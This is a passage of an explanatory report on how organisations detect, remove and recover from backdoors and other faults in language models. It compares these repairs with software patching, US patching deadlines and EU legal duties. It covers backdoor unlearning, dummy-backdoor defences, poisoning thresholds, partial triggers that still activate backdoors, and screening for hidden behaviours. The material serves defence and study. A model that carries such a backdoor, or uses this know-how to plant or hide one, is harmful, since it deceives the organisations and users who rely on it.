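Unlearning trains a model to lose one behaviour. For a backdoor with a known trigger, the training examples pair the trigger with an ordinary response, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, then removed them one at a time. Each removal took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens.

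Removing one backdoor often suppressed others that the training didn't include. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, for example, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also disabled one that switched it to French. Training on the same amount of clean text without any trigger had no effect. But two backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence kept working almost every time when the researchers removed other types, so a team can't assume that removing one backdoor will remove the rest.

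Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, used this side effect to counter backdoors whose triggers are unknown. They planted their own backdoor in a suspect model and then trained it away, hoping this would also remove the attacker's. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the attacker's backdoor then worked on 1–7% of triggered prompts, compared with 24–88% after ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama model's answers stayed about as helpful as before, but a Mistral model's average helpfulness score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10.

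The defender must know what the attacker wanted the backdoor to do, though. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult the user did not reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different aims, which would take more work and might damage the model.

Sometimes the team has found part of the poisoned data but does not know the trigger. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced an unlearning method for this situation. The method reduced a model's accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it was built on. *MUBox* (2025) tested other unlearning methods on image classifiers and found that their success depended heavily on the type of attack, even when the owner had identified the poisoned data.

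IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a programme on backdoors for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concluded that nobody had solved the problem of removing a backdoor completely and that defenders could not be certain a repaired model was clean. Two later methods, NEEDLE and the dummy backdoor, did better than most earlier ones, but researchers tested them mainly on small models with backdoors they had planted themselves. The report's conclusion therefore still seems right when a backdoor's trigger and purpose are unknown.

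### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If they know when a fault entered, they can go back to a checkpoint saved before it, remove the cause, and train again. This is the most thorough fix that lets a developer keep its own model, because the retrained model never acquires the fault.

The team must clean the data first, because leftover poisoned data can plant the backdoor again, as Schoepf and Foster point out. The cleaning may not have to be perfect. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor, while 250 succeeded. A team that removed 450 of 500 poisoned documents would leave only 50, which might be too few to work. But this threshold is for one simple backdoor, and another type could need fewer documents.

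Choosing the checkpoint is also difficult. The models that Lai and colleagues started from would have passed most tests, but training on clean data then activated the backdoor. Developers should therefore choose a checkpoint by the data it was trained on, not by how well it behaves.

How long retraining takes depends on how far back the developer has to go. If the fault entered during fine-tuning, the developer has to repeat only that stage and whatever followed it. For full training, a common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of text, would therefore need about 2 × 10²² operations. One chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take around 14,000 hours, and 100 such chips would take about six days. Unlearning a backdoor with 84 million tokens, as Bouger and colleagues did,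 would take one chip about four and a half hours on a model of that size. The largest commercial models are far bigger, and safety testing adds to the time.

The timing of a fix can matter as much as its cost. OpenAI first clearly saw the goblin problem in November 2025, but removed the faulty reward and filtered the training data too late for GPT-5.5. A correction made in training may reach users only with the model after next.

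### Replacement with another model

An organisation that downloaded a model usually has neither the training data nor the computers to retrain it. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that the scanner cannot repair a model, so the main option after a positive result is to discard it. This is sensible for most organisations, because a replacement public model is free and most of the expense is in adapting and retesting the application.

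A replacement model can have the same fault as the original. In CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model trained on R1's answers had largely the same bias, so switching to a model with a different name does not guarantee a fix. The replacement should come from a different family and, if possible, have a documented origin.

An organisation can also screen a candidate model without knowing what to look for. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), the researchers trained a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learned the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because those prompts didn't contain the backdoor's trigger. The researchers then ranked new prompts by how much the two models differed on them, and prompts related to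 the backdoor came near the top far more often than chance would explain. Someone still has to read the top-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common, and the trusted model has to be sound.

### Checking the repair

Testers should begin with the original failure, running each prompt from the incident several times with the same settings and tools.

The next test uses near variants of the original prompt. Microsoft found that incomplete or slightly altered triggers often activated a backdoor, and in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate a backdoor, wherever they appeared in the prompt. Similar triggers mostly failed to activate the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. A tester can't know in advance which kind of backdoor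 a model has, and a repair that blocks only the exact trigger may leave its variants working.

Tests of ordinary performance show whether the repair has damaged the model, but not whether the backdoor is gone. The team also needs to repeat the safety tests, even if the same repair method has worked safely before. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, the same fine-tuning method could reduce harmful answers in a Gemma model with one backdoor but greatly increase them in a model with a different backdoor.

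The number of tests determines how much a clean result means. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of answers. The chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials in a row | Highest likely failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 99 | 3% |
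| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first row applies to Iwahana and colleagues, who used 99 triggered prompts in each of their main tests. After they tried to remove three backdoors from the Mistral model, two of the backdoors worked on none of the 99 prompts. The true success rate for each of those two could still have been 3%, which would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

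If the trigger is unknown, the calculation still holds, but only for the kind of requests the team has sent. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary request in a million, 3,000 requests have only a 0.3% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 3 million requests, which is a month of traffic at 100,000 a day. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary traffic, testing on that traffic would never reveal it. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, and the failure rate on those requests may be close to 100%.

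A varied set of prompts doesn't help much either. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts on a broad range of topics, including a few deliberately close to the triggers. For each of their eight backdoored models, only 2 to 12 groups had any connection to the backdoor.

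## How does this compare with patching ordinary software?

Organisations are often slow to fix ordinary software too, even when a patch exists and attackers are already using the flaw. A provider can withdraw a hosted model faster than most organisations patch their servers. But finding every copy of a self-run model and repairing its weights are both harder than finding and patching installations of ordinary software.

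### How long organisations take to patch

The most widely cited figures come from an annual study of data breaches by Verizon, a US telecoms company. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* explains that the 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. For its patching figures, Verizon looked at flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* gives the results for more than 13,000 organisations:

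| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known exploited flaws that organisations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Median number of these flaws that an organisation had to fix | 11 | 16 |

An organisation that has patched 99 of its 100 affected servers has not fully fixed the flaw, so the 74% of flaws not fully fixed includes some that are nearly gone as well as some that nobody has touched. The 43-day median seems to run from when a scanner detects a flaw to when the organisation finishes patching it. Organisations didn't finish patching most of the flaws, so the median almost certainly covers only those they did finish, and the typical flaw lasts longer.

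Qualys, a security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, reports a median of only nine days. Its figure differs from Verizon's because Qualys counts every flaw on every machine separately (Abbasi, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). If a company patches nine servers on day 9 and the tenth on day 43, the median per server is nine days, but the full fix takes 43. For a compromised model, the time to a full fix is more useful, because one forgotten copy can keep doing harm.

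Patching seems to have slowed because there were more flaws to fix. Abbasi reports that the number of known exploited flaws across all the machines in the data rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Organisations fixed more of them than ever, yet 35% were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, up from 27% in 2024. Qualys sells patching tools, so it has an interest in showing that people can't keep up by hand, but Verizon's count of flaws per organisation also rose. By Qualys's measure, 2024 was the best year so far, and 2025 only fell back to the 2023 level. The fall from 38% to 26% may therefore make the long-term trend look worse than it is.

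### How quickly attackers move

Attackers often need much less than 43 days. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI is helping attackers cut the time to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days, which means attackers had, on average, a working attack before a patch existed.

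A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull the average below zero, so a negative average doesn't mean that most attacks start early. Qualys also tracked 52 high-profile flaws and found that attackers had found ways to exploit half of them before the public knew about them. Organisations fixed 88% of the 52 more slowly than attackers exploited them. But attackers had chosen to use all 52, and most published flaws are never attacked.

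Releasing a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) cites a Google report that criminals now use language models for this work. New model weights probably reveal less, since nobody can tell from billions of changed numbers what the developer meant to fix.

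A published jailbreak is easier to use than a published software flaw, because anyone who reads it can paste it into a chatbot, while turning a software flaw into a working attack usually takes some skill. There seems to be no figure for models comparable to Qualys's average, partly because few flaws in models have an official publication date to measure from.

### Log4Shell and the problem of location

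Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, shows how hard it can be to find every copy of ordinary software. The flaw was in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. If a program logged text in a certain form, Log4j could fetch code from an internet address in that text and run it. An attacker only had to get the text into a log, for instance by typing it into a login form.

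The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, released a patch almost immediately, but many organisations did not know which of their programs contained the library. Often it was there only because a program's developers had used a library that relied on another library that relied on Log4j. Google's engineers counted over 35,000 affected Java packages, about 8% of those on the main public repository, and most of them included Log4j only indirectly. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed the episode in 2022, reported that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

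The invented insurance company has a similar problem with its phone-notes model, because its contractor never declared the model's parent. But Log4j was easier to find because most copies contained the same files, and a scanner could open each program's archive and look for them. A fine-tuned or quantised model may share no weight files with its parent.

Log4j also had a simple stopgap for responders who could not install the patch. They could delete one small file from the library, which removed the dangerous feature and left the rest working. The nearest equivalent for a model is unloading a bad adapter. If the fault is in the base weights, deleting the faulty part means deleting the whole model.

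### The US government's patching deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive that the agency issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for fixing software flaws on the systems of federal civilian agencies. The previous rules gave agencies two weeks to fix most flaws in the KEV catalogue, whatever the circumstances. The deadline now depends on four questions:

- Can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network?
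- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does the attack give total control of the affected software, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers, which fit into four rows:

| Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
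|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

Any three of the four risk factors are enough for a three-day deadline. "Next upgrade" means the next major upgrade or rebuild the agency has scheduled for the machine. The forensic check investigates whether an attacker got in before the patch, since patching doesn't remove an intruder. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes this check as compulsory for every flaw in the KEV catalogue that gives total control, but CERT/CC's table exempts machines that are not exposed if the attack cannot be automated.

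The accompanying guidance also suggests an order of work for the most urgent cases. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, agencies should decide within two hours of a listing whether it needs this treatment, then save the contents of memory and other evidence before they patch, and finish a report within 72 hours. The same order suits a model that someone may have altered in memory.

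Agencies must start meeting the deadlines on 7 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they do. In an early analysis, CISA found that only 1% of flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that and doubts that over a hundred agencies can meet them. The law firm Wiley calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

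Agencies may also lack the answers they need. Under the directive, CISA is supposed to publish answers to three of the questions for every CVE, so that agencies only have to work out whether their machines are exposed. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found published assessments for only 45.8% of CVEs. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells a service that fills this gap.

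### Could the same deadlines apply to a model?

The four questions work for a flaw in AI software such as vLLM, because it is ordinary software, but they work less well for a fault in a model. The table below applies CERT/CC's definitions to four cases, assuming that none is in the KEV catalogue. The catalogue identifies flaws by CVE ID, and faults in weights seldom have one.

| Case | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Deadline |
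|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM's image-handling flaw on a server open to the internet | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| A published jailbreak for a public chatbot with no tools | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| A backdoor with an unknown trigger, in a model on an internal server | No | No | Partial | Next upgrade |
| A malicious pickle file on a data scientist's laptop | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |

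The deadlines for vLLM and the chatbot are reasonable. But waiting for the next upgrade would be far too slow for removing a malicious file from a laptop, and not much better for removing a backdoored model. Even if these two cases were in the KEV catalogue, the deadline would be 14 days. CISA wrote the deadlines for weaknesses that an attacker might use in future, whereas a malicious file or planted backdoor means that somebody has already attacked. The organisation should therefore treat either one as an incident and start containing it at once.

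Public exposure also needs a broader definition for models, one that covers any model that reads text from outsiders. An attacker may never be able to connect to the insurance company's claims-reader, but anyone can send the company a claim, and the model will read it. If the claim contains the backdoor's trigger, the attack gets through the firewall because it arrives as an ordinary claim. If outsiders can get text to the model and the attacker who planted the backdoor can automate its use, the deadline in the third row falls to 14 days.

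How much control an attacker gains depends on the application as well as the model. The same backdoor might produce a rude letter at one endpoint and approve a payment at another. CISA can publish a single rating of attacker control for each CVE, but someone running a model would have to rate each endpoint separately. CERT/CC's definition does suit models well in one way, because it treats a small random chance of total control as partial control. This would cover a jailbreak that works once in several hundred tries.

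The biggest obstacle is that the deadlines assume a patch exists. Wiley points out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws without one, which is the normal situation for a fault in weights. A deadline for containment would make more sense. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, already allows something close to this. Under its rules, a cloud provider doesn't have to fix a flaw fully by the deadline if it has reduced the risk enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet (FedRAMP, 2026). An organisation with a bad model could likewise have three days to cut off the model's tools and outside input, and longer to test a replacement.

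### Stage by stage

Set side by side, the two kinds of repair differ at every stage, and hosted models differ from self-run ones:

| Stage | Ordinary software | Hosted model | Self-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A scanner matches a CVE to the installed version | The provider finds the fault or receives a report; customers may get a notice or only see errors | Somebody has to come across a warning and match it to a file |
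| Location | A scanner or bill of materials lists most copies; libraries inside other libraries are harder to find | The provider knows its own servers; customers search their code and request logs for the model's name | A load log finds exact copies; derived copies need lineage records or comparisons of weights |
| Containment | The owner disconnects the machine or turns off the faulty feature | The provider blocks the model for everyone | The owner cuts off tools and stops each server |
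| Lasting fix | The owner installs a later version and confirms the version number | The provider restores, retrains or filters the model; customers retest their applications | The owner usually switches to another model and retests; repairs to weights are uncertain |

Models have a clear advantage only when a provider hosts them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in less than five hours, whereas Apache could not make anyone install the new version of Log4j. But this advantage comes from hosting and has little to do with AI. An email provider can fix its own servers just as quickly, without its users doing anything. Someone who downloads a model is in much the same position as someone who downloaded Log4j, but has fewer tools.

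Retesting can also cancel out part of the advantage. Customers rarely notice when an email provider patches a server, but when an AI provider replaces a model, every customer whose prompts or thresholds depended on the old one may need to retest them.

Compromised models take longer to find and fix than flaws in ordinary software, for three main reasons. The first is that models have no shared identifier like a CVE, so a warning may contain only a name that somebody else has changed.

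A compromised model also can't be fixed with a small patch. Retraining or replacing it can change any of its answers, so the team has to retest tasks unrelated to the fault.

The last reason is that nobody can be sure a repair to a model has worked. Software patches can also fail, and Log4j needed several releases within three weeks because the first did not fully solve the problem. But programmers could read the code, see what the first patch had missed and write a test for it. With a repaired model, even thousands of trials without a failure show only that the fault is rare on the kind of request the team tested.

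The five hours for Fable 5 and Verizon's 43 days measure different things, so they don't show that models are about 200 times faster to fix than ordinary software. The 43 days is the median time organisations took to install fixes on all of their affected machines, while the five hours is how long one company took to switch off one product under a government order. Fable 5 did not return for almost 19 days, and neither figure includes the time its customers spent changing and testing their applications. OpenAI's one-day rollback of GPT-4o is also a poor comparison, because the company already had a good version to restore.

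A fair comparison would need a list of known bad models, a large group of organisations that ran them, and the dates when each organisation found its first copy and removed its last. Logs of when models were loaded could supply those dates, but few organisations keep them, and nobody appears to collect them across companies.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Two EU laws deal with this kind of problem. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices. In December 2026, more of the duties on ordinary software are in force than of those on AI systems:

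| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules (AI Act, Article 20) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or 2028 |
| Suspend use of a system that presents a risk, and tell the provider and the authorities (AI Act, Article 26) | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | From December 2027 or 2028 |
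| Report serious incidents (AI Act, Article 73) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Unclear; probably little effect before December 2027 |
| Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures (AI Act, Article 55) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 |
| Report flaws that attackers are using (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Since September 2026 |
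| Handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates (Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | From December 2027 |

The AI Act's "high-risk" category includes systems that screen job applicants or set life insurance prices. Their providers were due to meet most of these duties from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly beforehand. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2028 for others, such as those built into products that the EU already regulates. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives 2027 or 2028 as the starting dates.

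The start date for incident reporting is less clear. The postponement covers the part of the Act with the main duties for high-risk systems, while Article 73, which requires the reports, is in a later part whose original date was 2 August 2026. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part. Regulators would probably struggle to enforce the duty before those rules apply. Once the duty applies, providers will have to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that the AI system caused it or probably did, and generally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is shorter if someone has died or the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure.

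Article 55 is currently the most important part of the AI Act for a fault in a widely used model. It requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But a "serious incident" means actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so a developer that found a backdoor before anyone exploited it might have nothing to report under this article.

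The Cyber Resilience Act requires a faster response. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it. This last duty is the most valuable to users because it would give them the direct warning that people who downloaded the malicious files from Hugging Face never received.

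But it is uncertain how far this law covers models. A model inside a commercial product, such as a voice assistant, falls under the Act as part of that product. A weights file on its own may not, because the Act defines software as computer code, and weights are numbers that code reads. A hosted model that customers use only over the network will usually fall outside the Act too, unless a product depends on it to work. The Act also largely exempts free software that nobody sells, which would exclude many of the models on Hugging Face even if weights counted as software.

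### The cost of hurrying

A rushed fix can itself cause an outage. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified information went offline. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on urgent patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and after the patches some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The agency said the network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since administrators often install patches during scheduled maintenance.

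The other large outages that month are much weaker evidence against hurrying. Microsoft traced the failure of its email and office services partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had been rolling out since the summer, so a slow release did not prevent the problem. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Neither company mentioned rushed security work, and the government found no sign that the outages were connected. But Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP patches caused some limited outages and delays elsewhere.

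Pressure to patch quickly is likely to grow. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. If that continues, engineers will receive more urgent warnings and have less time to test each patch, without a matching improvement in the patches themselves.

A rushed model replacement can go wrong without anyone noticing. If a server doesn't restart after a software patch, engineers notice within minutes and can usually restore the old version while they investigate. But a replacement model nearly always starts and gives plausible answers. If the insurance company went back to version 6 of claims-reader without lowering its threshold, it might miss suspicious claims for months without seeing an error message.

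It makes more sense to rush containment than replacement. Within an hour, an engineer can take away a model's tools or send its work to human staff, and can reverse either step if the warning turns out to be false. Choosing and testing a new model should take as long as it needs. This approach is harder where people depend on the model from minute to minute, as they might in a hospital, because switching it off could do more harm than the fault. An organisation in that position needs to test a substitute before any warning arrives.
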